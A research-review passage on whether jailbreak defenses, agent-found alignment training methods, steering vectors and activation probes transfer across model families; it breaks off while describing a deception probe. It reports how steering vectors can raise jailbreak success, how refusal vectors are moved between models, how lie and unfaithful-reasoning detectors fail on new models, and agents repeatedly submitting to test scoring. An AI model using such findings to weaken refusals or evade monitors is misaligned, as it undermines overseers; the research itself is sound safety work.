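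On Llama-3, all four defenses kept the ASR below 7 percent, so a developer who tested only on that model would have little reason to prefer one. On the other families, circuit breakers ranged from a perfect score on Yi to almost no effect on Gemma-2. RepBend did better than circuit breakers by more than 50 points on Qwen3 but worse by more than 45 on Mistral. LAT's ASR of zero on Yi and Qwen3 is not evidence that it is a good defense, because the models trained with it fully answered less than 1 percent of a set of harmless prompts.

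Results also varied on harmful requests made without an attack. Circuit breakers cut the share that Mistral answered from 40.6 to 0.0 percent but raised the share that Yi answered from 27.0 to 50.3 percent. On Llama-3, Muhamed and colleagues measured a rise from 3.8 to 11.3 percent, whereas Zou and colleagues had measured a fall from 12.4 to 1.2 percent. The two teams used different judges, which may explain some of the disagreement. A model with circuit breakers can begin a helpful answer and then keep repeating the same word, and judges may differ on whether that counts as answering.

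Not all of the spread can be attributed to the methods themselves. The three versions of circuit breakers differed only in α. Muhamed and colleagues set the target layers by a rule, using a block in the last 30 to 50 percent of each model, while Zou and colleagues had targeted layers 10 and 20 of 32. The sweep therefore barely varied the layers and step counts, which Yunis and colleagues found important, and a wider search might make circuit breakers work on Qwen3 or Gemma-2.

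The defenses also received unequal tuning, with 30 trials per model for the new defense and at most five for each trained defense. Much of this difference is due to running time, since one trial took about two minutes for the new defense, an hour for circuit breakers and 15 hours for LAT. The teams behind the released Llama-3 models may have tuned more thoroughly than Muhamed and colleagues could on the other five, so the difference between the top row and the rest may partly reflect tuning effort as well as the change of model. Still, a team that applies a published defense to its own model is in much the same position as Muhamed and colleagues, with a paper to follow and time for only a handful of runs.

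### Methods that AI agents found on small models

AI agents can now invent training methods as well as tune them. They try far more ideas than a human team would, usually on small models because each trial takes little compute. This creates more opportunity to overfit to those models. Two studies by researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators applied the resulting methods to larger models and got different results.

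#### Learning from a weaker teacher

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which they gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The weaker model stands in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model was Qwen1.5-0.5B and the strong one was Qwen3-4B. The models' main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer.

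The measure is the performance gap recovered, (s − w)/(c − w), where w is the weak model's score, c is the strong model's score after training on correct labels, and s is the strong model's score after training with the method being tested. If w is 60, c is 80 and s is 75, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 at best. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

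Some of that 0.97 may be luck, because the agents could submit answers for scoring on the test data any number of times. In one extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting point, kept the best one and used it to train the next generation. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the ideas on new tasks with the same kind of Qwen models, allowing new settings but no changes to the method. The best idea worked for checking both mathematics and code. The other worked only for mathematics, because it relies on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much worse for code.

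The test on a production model used a different method from the one that scored 0.97. Called EM posterior, it had recovered 0.78 of the gap on Qwen. It works in four stages:

1. The untrained strong model compares each pair of responses under several differently worded prompts, in both orders. The gap between the probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" shows which response it favors and how strongly.
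2. A statistical model estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, for instance when the teacher is unsure or the two models disagree.
3. Bayes' rule combines the teacher's label with the strong model's preference to give a corrected label.
4. The strong model trains on the corrected labels. Its improved predictions then go into a new estimate of the teacher's errors, and the cycle repeats.

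On Claude Sonnet 4, the best configuration gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The strong model's preferences between "A" and "B" were too weak to correct the labels, so stage 3 had little useful input. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge, since they asked only for a single-letter answer and did not try having the model reason first.

The test on Sonnet 4 also used a different dataset of preferences and Anthropic's production training system, so nobody can tell how much of the failure came from changing the model. Running the same method on Qwen with the new dataset, or on Sonnet 4 with the old one, would have separated the effect of the model from that of the dataset. A gain of 0.5 points on an evaluation also can't be compared directly with a recovered share of 0.78. The case does suggest a plausible mechanism, since the failure on code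 had a similar cause. Both methods depend on the strong model having useful opinions before training, and in both failures those opinions were too poor to help.

Testing on small models can also rule out methods that would work on larger ones. Ideas that used reinforcement learning (training by reward) or put examples in the prompt mostly failed on the Qwen models, which were too limited to benefit. Wen and colleagues think these ideas might work on more capable models. A transfer test would miss such methods because it covers only those that succeeded on the small models.

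#### Ten failures, ten recipes

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) obtained better transfer in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August. They set agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures, with one small development model for each:

| Development model | Failures |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | sycophancy, prompt injection, reward hacking |
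| Phi-4-mini | jailbreaks, privacy violation |
| Llama-3.2-3B | power seeking, hallucination |
| Olmo-3-7B | social bias, concealing uncertainty |
| Gemma-2-2B | deception |

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The score combined three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method got zero unless it improved on every benchmark. This gave the agents a reason to fix the failure broadly. In a separate test, methods tuned on a single benchmark did not generalize.

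The leading method improved on the untreated model for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then reran a selected method for each failure on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains remained. At both sizes, the treated models also did better on almost every failure when tested with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and tries to provoke another into misbehaving over several turns. The Petri result is the cleaner test because they had used the unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods.

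These methods may have carried over when EM posterior did not partly because the tests differed. Chen and colleagues kept each failure's benchmark and changed the model, while Wen and colleagues changed nearly everything at once. Another possible reason is that 74 percent of the agents' methods built training data from the model's own responses. Rerunning such a method on a larger model generates new data suited to that model, so part of the adaptation happens automatically. But using a model's own outputs doesn't guarantee that a method will carry over, since EM posterior also draws on the strong model's own predictions.

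The larger models test whether a method works at a larger scale, which is an easier test than a change of family if the larger model is from the same family as the smaller one. A method that exploits a quirk of Gemma 2 could work on every size of Gemma 2 and on no other model. A direct test of transfer between families would take the deception method found on Gemma and run it on the Llama, Qwen, Phi and Olmo models used for the other failures. The study also has only one larger model per failure, so it can't show how much a method's benefit varies between target models. That variation was the main problem in the sweep of older defenses.

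The methods that produced gains on the small models may also have reduced their general ability. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly did so, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but it is hard to explain all ten that way.

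Chen and colleagues also ran new searches on GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, with 12 agents working on each model for a week, and reduced the ten failures there too. In another search, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which reached an alignment score of 65 percent in about 60 hours, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Each search started afresh, so these results don't show whether a method found on one model works on another. They do suggest that a developer with a small model could afford to repeat the whole search instead of borrowing a method. An agent costs roughly $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost under $1,000, not counting the chips that do the training. On a large model, the training runs would cost far more than the agents.

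### When only some models have the failure

A training method can also fail to transfer because the target model doesn't have the problem the method is meant to fix. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. Researchers tried to reproduce it on 12 open models and found it consistently in only two.

A training method meant to fix the problem would have to be developed on a model that shows it. Most other models don't, so the method would seem to work on them even if it did nothing. Only the two models that show the effect consistently could be used for a clear test. If one were used to develop the method, only the other would be left to test it on, and success there would not show whether the method works on a future model that develops the problem for other reasons.

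Chen and colleagues faced a milder version of this difficulty. For each failure, they considered only models whose scores before the remedy left room to improve on every benchmark, and chose the one with the most room. They also excluded scores near zero, because a very low score may mean that a model can't do the task at all. These rules make sense for finding a remedy, but they mean that each remedy was developed on a model with an unusually clear case of the failure. If a model rarely gives in to a user's mistaken belief, the same amount of training against sycophancy might make it reject valid corrections.

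## Do steering methods work across model families?

How well steering works across model families depends on the method. DoLa helps Llama 1 and hardly any other family, while vectors that make a model refuse have worked on most models researchers have tried. Even then, the best layer and strength differ from model to model, and a developer who reuses one model's settings on another can lose the whole effect.

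### How steering vectors work

The most common recipe, contrastive activation addition, needs pairs of texts that differ only in the behavior of interest. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which shows the behavior. They ran the model on each question twice, once with each answer filled in, and recorded the activations a_L at layer L, at the position of the answer. For n questions x_i with answers y_i⁺ (shows the behavior) and y_i⁻ (doesn't), the steering vector is the average difference:

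v = (1/n) Σ_i [a_L(x_i, y_i⁺) − a_L(x_i, y_i⁻)]

Subtracting removes what the two versions share, such as the topic of the question, and averaging reduces the effect of quirks in individual questions. To steer the model, a developer adds λv to the activations h at layer L while the model runs. A positive strength λ pushes the model toward the behavior, and a negative one pushes it away. A refusal vector is similarly the difference between the average activations on harmful requests and those on harmless requests.

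The numbers in v are meaningful only in the model that produced them. Training starts from random parameters, so the 500th activation in a Llama model has no particular relation to the 500th in a Qwen model, even if their layers have the same width. Adding a raw vector from one model to the other's activations amounts to steering in a random direction.

Steering strengths don't carry over either, because the scale of activations differs greatly between models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) measured how much activations vary among texts of the same kind. The average variance per activation was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. Adding 1 to an activation would move it ten standard deviations in Llama and roughly a seventieth of one in Gemma.

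The choice to steer with the mean difference seems safer to reuse across models. Sadeghi and Becker compared it with directions closer to the one that best detects a concept, using three models from three families. In all three, steering worked best with directions nearer the mean difference, for both truthfulness and sentiment.

### DoLa beyond Llama 1

DoLa adds no vector. It rests on the idea that a model settles on facts gradually, so that a tempting wrong answer is already strong in the early layers while the correct one gains ground later. For each new word, it proceeds as follows:

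1. It passes the activations of several earlier layers through the model's output step, which gives a provisional prediction for each layer.
2. It selects the early layer whose prediction differs most from the final one.
3. It scores each word by log(q_final / q_early), the logarithm of the word's final probability over its early probability, and turns the scores back into probabilities. A cutoff α removes words that the final layer considers too unlikely.

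Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia. An early layer gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.40 and "Canberra" 0.05, and the final layer gives them 0.45 and 0.40. Without DoLa, the model would pick Sydney. DoLa picks Canberra because its probability grew by a factor of 8 between the two layers, while Sydney's grew by a factor of only about 1.1.

Da Silva and colleagues retested DoLa on two multiple-choice tests. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and in FACTOR the model has to pick the true continuation of a news text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

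| Model | TruthfulQA, no DoLa | TruthfulQA, DoLa | FACTOR, no DoLa | FACTOR, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 | 32 | 58 | 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 | 29 | 72 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 26 | 51 | 48 |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 | 37 | 69 | 68 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 | 25 | 67 | 67 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 | 34 | 83 | 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 35 | 85 | 86 |
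| Qwen 2 72B | 44 | 39 | 82 | 82 |

Apart from Llama 1, DoLa improved TruthfulQA scores only for Pythia, and it lowered Pythia's score on FACTOR. Five models stayed about the same on TruthfulQA and three got worse. These are each model's best results over four ranges of candidate layers and six values of α, which favors DoLa. The choice of layers made little difference, so a wider search probably wouldn't make the method work.

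The retest also shrank the gain on Llama 1 itself. Chuang and colleagues had added up DoLa's scores over the words of an answer without first turning them back into probabilities. The scores were all above zero, so longer answers got higher totals. On a version of TruthfulQA with several correct answers per question, correcting this cut the gain from 23 points to 11. On the version in the table, Llama 1 scored at most 25 percent with the original cutoff of α = 0.1, which is no better than without DoLa. It reached 32 percent only when the cutoff was removed (α = 0). The scoring error could have inflated DoLa's results on other models too, so a transfer test that reused the original scoring might have missed the problem.

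To find out why DoLa fails, Da Silva and colleagues plotted each layer's provisional predictions. The probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stay low through the early layers, then begin to rise at the same layer. In the example, an early layer would give Sydney and Canberra perhaps 0.01 each. The ratios of final to early probability would then be 45 and 40, so Sydney would still rank first.

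This explains why the contrast is usually uninformative, but not why Llama 1 is different. Da Silva and colleagues suspected the second stage of training that many newer models go through. They tested this on OLMo, whose developers publish intermediate versions, and found the same late rise after only 100 billion tokens of training, well before the second stage. Success also didn't correlate with the number of layers, the vocabulary size or other design features.

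### Function vectors and task vectors

Function vectors and task vectors are two ways to replace the worked examples in a prompt. To make a task vector, a developer runs the model on a prompt with five examples, such as words and their antonyms, and copies the activations at one layer. Writing them over the same layer's activations on a prompt without examples should make the model produce antonyms. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between words. The developer chooses the heads whose individual average outputs best restore the right answer when the examples in a prompt are misleading.

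Da Silva and colleagues tested both on up to 36 models from 14 families, using 11 tasks such as antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. The table shows the percentage of model-task pairs in which the vector recovered a given fraction of the model's five-example score.

| Method | At least half | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
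| Function vector, full search | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector, best layer | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

The default settings use few heads and a strength of 1, while the search covers up to 1,024 heads and strengths from 0.5 to 64. The difference between the first two rows is probably smaller than the full effect of tuning, because Da Silva and colleagues appear to have picked the best layer for each pair even in the default row.

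The number of heads in a function vector is a setting that can matter a lot. Function vectors are based on the assumption that a handful of heads carry a task. That holds for naming capitals on GPT-J, the model used for much of the original work, where a vector from 2 of the 448 heads nearly matched the best result. On Mistral-7B v0.3, the vector did nothing useful for the same task until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. A search can make up for the wrong assumption here by adding heads, but DoLa has no setting that would do the same.

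Some of the failures that remain after the full search may not be due to the change of model. Steering worked poorly for translation out of English on many models, and it might work poorly on the development model too. Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, helped function vectors and hurt task vectors on average, so evidence about one method is a poor guide to the other.

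All three methods target factual accuracy or simple word tasks. These results are a reason to be wary of assumptions that developers have checked on only a few models, but the results don't show how often steering vectors for refusal or honesty fail.

### Does steerability depend on the behavior or the model?

Tan and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They steered Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B on 40 sets of questions, most of them about an assistant's personality and attitudes. At seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, they measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that shows the behavior. They defined the behavior's steerability as the slope of this preference against strength. They built the vectors and chose the layer separately for each model, using layer 13 for Llama and layer 21 for Qwen.

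Behaviors that were easy to steer on one model tended to be easy to steer on the other. The Spearman correlation was 0.77, but 0.59 when added instructions pushed the model toward or away from the behavior. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

This is compatible with large differences between models. Write the steerability of behavior b on model m as:

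s(b, m) = A(m) + B(b) + E(b, m)

A is how steerable the model is overall, B is how steerable the behavior is on any model, and E is the effect specific to their combination. A correlation across behaviors is unaffected by A. If three behaviors score 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 on one model and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on another, the correlation is 1, although steering barely works on the second model. Da Silva and colleagues counted how many pairs passed a fixed threshold, which depends on all three terms. Tan and colleagues also chose the layer separately for each model, which removed part of the tuning gap before they compared results.

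Some tension remains between these findings. Da Silva and colleagues found almost no pattern in which tasks function vectors handle well, apart from the trouble with translation out of English. The correlation of 0.77 comes from a single pair of models, whereas 36 models form 630 pairs, and nobody knows whether that one pair is typical. Squaring the correlations shows that the two rankings share 59 percent of their variation for ordinary prompts and 34 percent for the altered ones. Noise may account for part of the rest, but there is room for effects specific to one model. The shared question format could also have raised the agreement. Tan and colleagues found that steering often works better when the desired answer is "A" rather than "B", or "Yes" rather than "No", with the preference depending on the dataset.

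If steerability depends on the data, a developer might be able to predict it before steering. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found two predictors across 36 behaviors on Llama-2-7B:

- **Agreement.** The differences from single questions should point in similar directions. If they have equal length and an average cosine of c with each other, then with many questions each has a cosine of about √c with their average, the steering vector. At c = 0.81 that is 0.9. At c = 0.04 it is 0.2, so the vector has little to do with any single question.
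- **Separation.** The activations for the two kinds of answer should form separate clusters along the steering vector, with little overlap.

Steering had larger effects and backfired less often for behaviors that did well on these measures. Depending on the behavior, it had the opposite of its intended effect on 3 to 50 percent of test questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) attributes these failures to the method's simplicity, since one straight direction can't approximate every behavior.

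Both measures need only the target model's activations on the training questions, so they are easy to check on a new model. However, both papers used only Llama-2-7B. They show which behaviors respond to steering on that model, but it remains untested whether the same measures predict which models respond.

### Vectors that change refusal

In a more direct test for safety, *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) built a refusal vector separately on each of 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They then checked whether adding the vector made the model refuse harmless requests. Developers don't want that outcome, but it is a simple way to see whether the vector controls refusal. With a suitable layer and strength, ten of the models refused at least half of the harmless requests. Mistral-7B never refused more than 20 percent.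 Without steering, it refused only 9 percent of harmful requests, so it may have had little refusal behavior to amplify.

The right layer varied sharply. The table gives the highest share of harmless requests refused, in percent, over five strengths.

| Model | A quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56 | 100 | 98 |
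| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Refusal vectors work equally well on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-72B when tuned for each model, but using Llama's halfway setting on Qwen creates a 100-point gap. A developer who did this would wrongly conclude that refusal vectors don't work on Qwen. The smallest strength that worked ranged from 0.1 on Gemma-2-27B to 0.8 on several other models, even though Armstrong and colleagues had scaled it to the typical length of each model's activations.

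Steering a model toward a trait unrelated to refusal can also change how often it refuses. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) built vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5. They measured the attack success rate on JailbreakBench, with and without two simple jailbreaks. Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised the rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

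On five of the six models, most of this variation depended on how closely each trait vector aligned with the model's own refusal vector. Li and colleagues measured this alignment as the cosine between the two vectors. Under one of the jailbreaks, the correlation between this cosine and the trait vector's effect on attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95, meaning that vectors pointing against refusal made attacks more successful. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no clear relationship.

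The same overlap affected different models very differently. The slope of the regression line ranged from −37 on Llama-2-7B to −193 on Qwen2.5-32B, which Li and colleagues interpreted as a sign that larger models are more sensitive. But the slopes for the three models with about 7 billion parameters ranged from −37 to −125, so family seems to matter as well as size. The vectors were also left at their natural lengths, and longer vectors would make a model's slope steeper.

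Overlap between a trait vector and the refusal vector is more useful as a warning sign than as something to remove. When Li and colleagues subtracted the part of each trait vector that lay along the refusal vector, the average change in attack success shrank by only 11 to 25 percent, depending on the model. Refusal may involve more than one direction, or later layers may recreate what the subtraction removed. A developer who adds any steering vector to a new model would therefore need to test that model's refusals again, even if the vector is meant for something unrelated to safety.

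### Translating a vector into another model

A raw vector fits one model, but a developer can translate it. The usual method is to run models A and B on the same unlabeled texts and fit a linear map from A's activations to B's:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

An affine map from model A's activations to model B's, h_B = M h_A + b, can also transfer a steering vector between the models. The vector is a difference between activations, so the offset b cancels and the translated vector is v_B = M v_A. Researchers use similar maps to transfer probes.

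Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, moved vectors from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. A translated refusal vector had about the same effect as one built on the larger model, though each point on their curves averages only 15 responses. They limited their hypothesis to models that share training data and a vocabulary. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) worked on the same problem concurrently and relied mainly on nonlinear maps. Bello and colleagues report that Oozeer's team had mixed or negative results with linear ones. Armstrong and colleagues add that the team's earlier work covered refusal and the removal of backdoors (hidden behaviors set off by a trigger) in models of up to 3 billion parameters. The team trained its maps on each task's own texts.

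The choice of texts matters a great deal. Armstrong and colleagues translated refusal vectors between 100 ordered pairs of models and measured recovery, which is the translated vector's effect as a percentage of the effect of the target model's own vector. If the target's own vector raises refusals by 80 points and the translated one raises them by 40, recovery is 50 percent.

| Texts used to fit the map | Average recovery (%) |
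|---|---|
| Math word problems only | 2 |
| Ordinary questions from nine fields | 54 |
| The same, plus harmful and harmless requests from other collections | 88 |
| The same, plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests of the kind that defined the vector | 102 |

The reason is that the map is fitted with ridge regression, which penalizes large entries in M. Ridge regression preserves about s²/(s² + k) of the true relationship along a given direction, where s² is the total squared spread of the texts' activations in that direction and k is the size of the penalty. Math problems include no harmful requests, so their activations barely vary along the refusal direction, s² is close to zero, and the map loses almost all of the vector. A few dozen relevant requests supply the missing variation.

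Once the map's training data included such requests, model family and size hardly mattered. Recovery was 102 percent both within and between families, and a vector from Llama-3.2-1B worked as well on Llama-3.1-70B as the larger model's own vector. Random directions recovered at most 1 percent. This control is essential because in work by Syed (2026), cited by Armstrong and colleagues, a translated misalignment vector changed behavior across four families, but random vectors changed it about as much.

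These results only test whether the vector transfers, because Armstrong and colleagues chose the layer and strength for each target using the target's own vector. They also excluded Mistral-7B as a target because its own vector didn't work. Translation saves little effort for refusal, since a vector built directly on the target from the same 32 requests recovered 97 percent without a second model. The experiment is mainly useful as evidence that different families represent refusal in corresponding ways, which makes it plausible that the recipe will keep working on new families.

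For other concepts, maps fitted on neutral text give results similar to the 54 percent in the table. Sadeghi and Becker translated truthfulness and sentiment vectors among Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They compared vectors at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences equally, so that a vector could not have a larger effect just because it was applied more strongly. The translated vectors had 44 to 93 percent of the effect of the target model's own vectors. The maps fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, which may explain part of the loss.

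Results are less consistent for agents that use software tools. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) translated vectors associated with harmful tool use from a smaller to a larger model in each of three families, using maps fitted only on harmless tasks. Steering away from harmful actions cut their rate by 35 points on Llama-3.1-70B, though estimates ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on the judge, and by 8 points on Ministral-3-14B. Qwen3.5-27B attempted no relevant actions during tuning, so there was nothing to reduce. Bonás and colleagues also steered toward harmful actions to test whether the vectors had a causal effect. The translated vector had a much stronger effect than the model's own vector on Qwen and a much weaker one on Llama, where a control vector made from shuffled labels also had a stronger effect than the translated one.

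*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes an alternative to linear maps for translating steering vectors between models. It uses a dictionary of features learned jointly from both models. A sycophancy vector from a Llama model, rewritten in terms of the shared features, produced similar sycophancy in a Qwen model.

A translated vector can steer the target model even if it doesn't closely resemble the target's own vector. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports translated emotion vectors that steered their targets despite cosines of only 0.18 to 0.29 with the targets' own vectors, although mapping didn't help every pair of models. Within Llama-2-7B, Braun and colleagues found that vectors built from differently worded prompts performed about equally well despite cosines as low as 0.07.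 Comparing a translated vector with the target's own therefore can't replace steering the target and measuring the effect.

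## Do probes that read a model's activations work across models?

Probes work across models most reliably when they detect a property of the input text, such as whether a prompt is unsafe. Probes for a model's own behavior, such as lying or flattering a user, are less dependable. Some lie detectors separate lies from honest statements well on one model but do worse than chance on another, even when developers rebuild them for each model.

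### How to build a linear probe

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a model's activations and flags a text if the sum is high enough:

s(x) = w · h_L(x), with a flag if s(x) > τ

Here h_L(x) is the list of activations at layer L for the text x, w contains one weight per activation, and τ is the threshold. Building a probe involves five choices:

1. **Data.** The developer collects texts that have the property and texts that don't, such as lies and honest answers.
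2. **Layer.** The developer tries several layers and keeps the one where the probe best separates labeled texts that played no part in setting the weights.
3. **Token position.** A model produces a separate list of activations for every token. The probe can read the last token or average over the whole response.
4. **Weights.** The simplest choice is the difference between the two classes' average activations, w = μ₁ − μ₀, which is also how developers make a steering vector. Logistic regression instead searches for the weights that make the labels most probable.
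5. **Threshold.** The developer sets τ on further labeled texts, or so that the probe flags, say, 1 percent of ordinary answers.

A fair test of a probe requires separate data for choosing its layer and setting its threshold. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built probes that detect whether a case breaks a regulation. They used 40 percent of their labeled pairs to train the weights and 20 percent each to choose the layer, set the threshold and run the final test.

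A probe's weights affect how well it transfers to other models. Logistic regression roughly divides the difference between the class means on each activation by that activation's variance within a class. Suppose the means differ by 2 on a noisy activation with a variance of 4, and by 1 on a quiet activation with a variance of 0.1. Using the mean differences as weights gives 2 and 1, while dividing by the variances gives 0.5 and 10. The logistic regression probe relies almost entirely on the quiet activation. That may work best on the development model, but on another model a small error in that activation could distort the probe's score.

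Researchers can use a probe on a new model in two ways. They can rebuild it by repeating the steps above on the new model, which tests whether the method transfers. Or they can move it by translating the trained probe's weights to fit the new model's activations, which tests whether the probe itself transfers. Only rebuilding requires running labeled texts through the new model.

### Moving a trained probe

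To move a probe from model A to model B, a developer needs a map that estimates A's activations from B's:

h_A ≈ R h_B + c

Putting this estimate into the probe's formula gives w_A · h_A ≈ (Rᵀw_A) · h_B + w_A · c, so the moved probe has the weights w_B = Rᵀw_A. The last term shifts every score by the same amount, so the threshold has to shift with it. A steering vector needs a map in the opposite direction, from A to B, because it changes B's activations instead of reading them.

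As with steering vectors, developers fit the map to both models' activations on the same unlabeled texts. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral sentences to move truthfulness and sentiment probes among their Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They divided each moved probe's above-chance AUROC (AUROC minus 0.5) by that of the target model's own probe. For example, a moved probe scoring 0.84 against the target's own 0.90 keeps 0.34/0.40 = 85 percent. Averages ranged from 81 to 91 percent, and probes generally kept more of their performance than translated steering vectors did.

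Alpman and Altun (2026) ran a larger test in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, using six models from four families, or 30 ordered pairs. They fitted each map on 600 sentences and restricted it to rotating activations, without stretching some directions more than others. They read the last token of each prompt at 60 percent of each model's depth, so they did not tune the layer on the target model. The table shows AUROC on the target model.

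| Property | Target's own mean-difference probe | Moved mean-difference probe | Moved logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Math problems | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Truthfulness | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The mean-difference probe transferred better than the logistic regression probe on all four properties. On sycophancy, the logistic probe trained on the target model scored 0.82, better than its mean-difference counterpart, but the transferred logistic probe did much worse. Choosing the probe that scored best on the development model would therefore have been a mistake. Alpman and Altun attribute the difference to the weight that logistic regression puts on directions with little variance, as in the example above.

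Sycophancy also differs from the other properties because the correct label depends on the model. A prompt counts as sycophantic here only if the target model changes its answer to agree with the user, whereas an unsafe prompt is unsafe for every model. On one subset of prompts, the models' labels agreed only slightly more than chance (κ = 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), and this disagreement accounted for almost all of the mean-difference probe's loss. No map between activations could remove this loss, because the models behave differently. Over all the prompts, however, about two thirds of the loss came from translating the weights.

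A map that predicts activations more accurately doesn't necessarily transfer probes better. Alpman and Altun tried maps more flexible than a rotation, using up to 20,000 sentences. These maps fitted the activations better than a rotation did but transferred probes less well. They shrank some directions more than others, which tilted the probes away from the directions that mattered.

Weaker evidence also suggests that linear maps capture much of what models share. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) fitted maps between five models on 128 inputs and tested whether an input's mapped activations landed closest to that input's activations in the other model. They did so 70 to 97 percent of the time, against 3 percent by chance. Telling 32 inputs apart is easy, though, and a map can do this while losing the one direction a safety probe needs. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language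 Models With Model Stitching* (2025), a probe moved from a model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model.

Moving a probe from one model to another rarely saves much work when labeled texts are available. In Alpman and Altun's tests, a moved probe performed as well as a new one built from at most 4 labeled examples for unsafe prompts, 21 for truthfulness and 57 for math problems. They recommend building a new probe if the original texts still exist. Moving a probe is useful when the developer has deleted the texts, can't share them for privacy reasons, or never owned them.

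### SIFT and Rift

Two detectors avoid translating weights by describing activations in a form that any model can supply. They reach very different conclusions about transfer.

*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network instead of a linear probe to try to detect unfaithful reasoning, where the reasoning a model writes down is not what led to its answer. The network's inputs include how far activations move between consecutive layers and consecutive tokens, how early the final answer becomes readable, and how stable the model's attention is. Each distance is a single number however wide the model is, so the detector can run on models of different widths.

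| Training on Llama 3, testing on Mistral | AUROC |
|---|---|
| SIFT as designed | 0.65 |
| With aligned representations | 0.69 |
| With four training models, no alignment | 0.65 |
| With both | 0.71 |

SIFT scored 0.78 on Llama 3 itself, so it lost almost half of its above-chance performance when the model changed. Alignment penalizes differences between the features that SIFT extracts from the two models during training. This recovers part of the lost performance, but it requires activations from Mistral, so Mistral is no longer a held-out model. Mohammad and colleagues count Llama 3 and Mistral as one family, although different companies trained them.

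One of their smaller experiments shows overfitting more directly. They trained versions of SIFT that each used only one kind of input. The version that used only how early the answer becomes readable scored 0.74 on Llama 3, the development model, where the full detector scored 0.78. On Mistral, the target, it scored 0.67 and the full detector scored 0.65. The additional inputs therefore helped on Llama 3 but were useless or harmful on Mistral. The version that used only attention stability fell from 0.68 on Llama 3 to 0.54 on Mistral.

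The broader figures are less trustworthy. Mohammad and colleagues report results for eight models, with an average AUROC of 0.58 on new models, rising to 0.65 with four training models. But the eight include Claude 3 and GPT-4o, whose activations outside researchers can't read, and another of their tables lists SIFT's average across models as 0.68.

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, reports much better transfer for a deception probe. The method runs every model on the same 48 neutral prompts, a₁ to a₄₈, and describes any other text by how similar its activations are to each of theirs:

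r(x) = [cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(a₄₈))]

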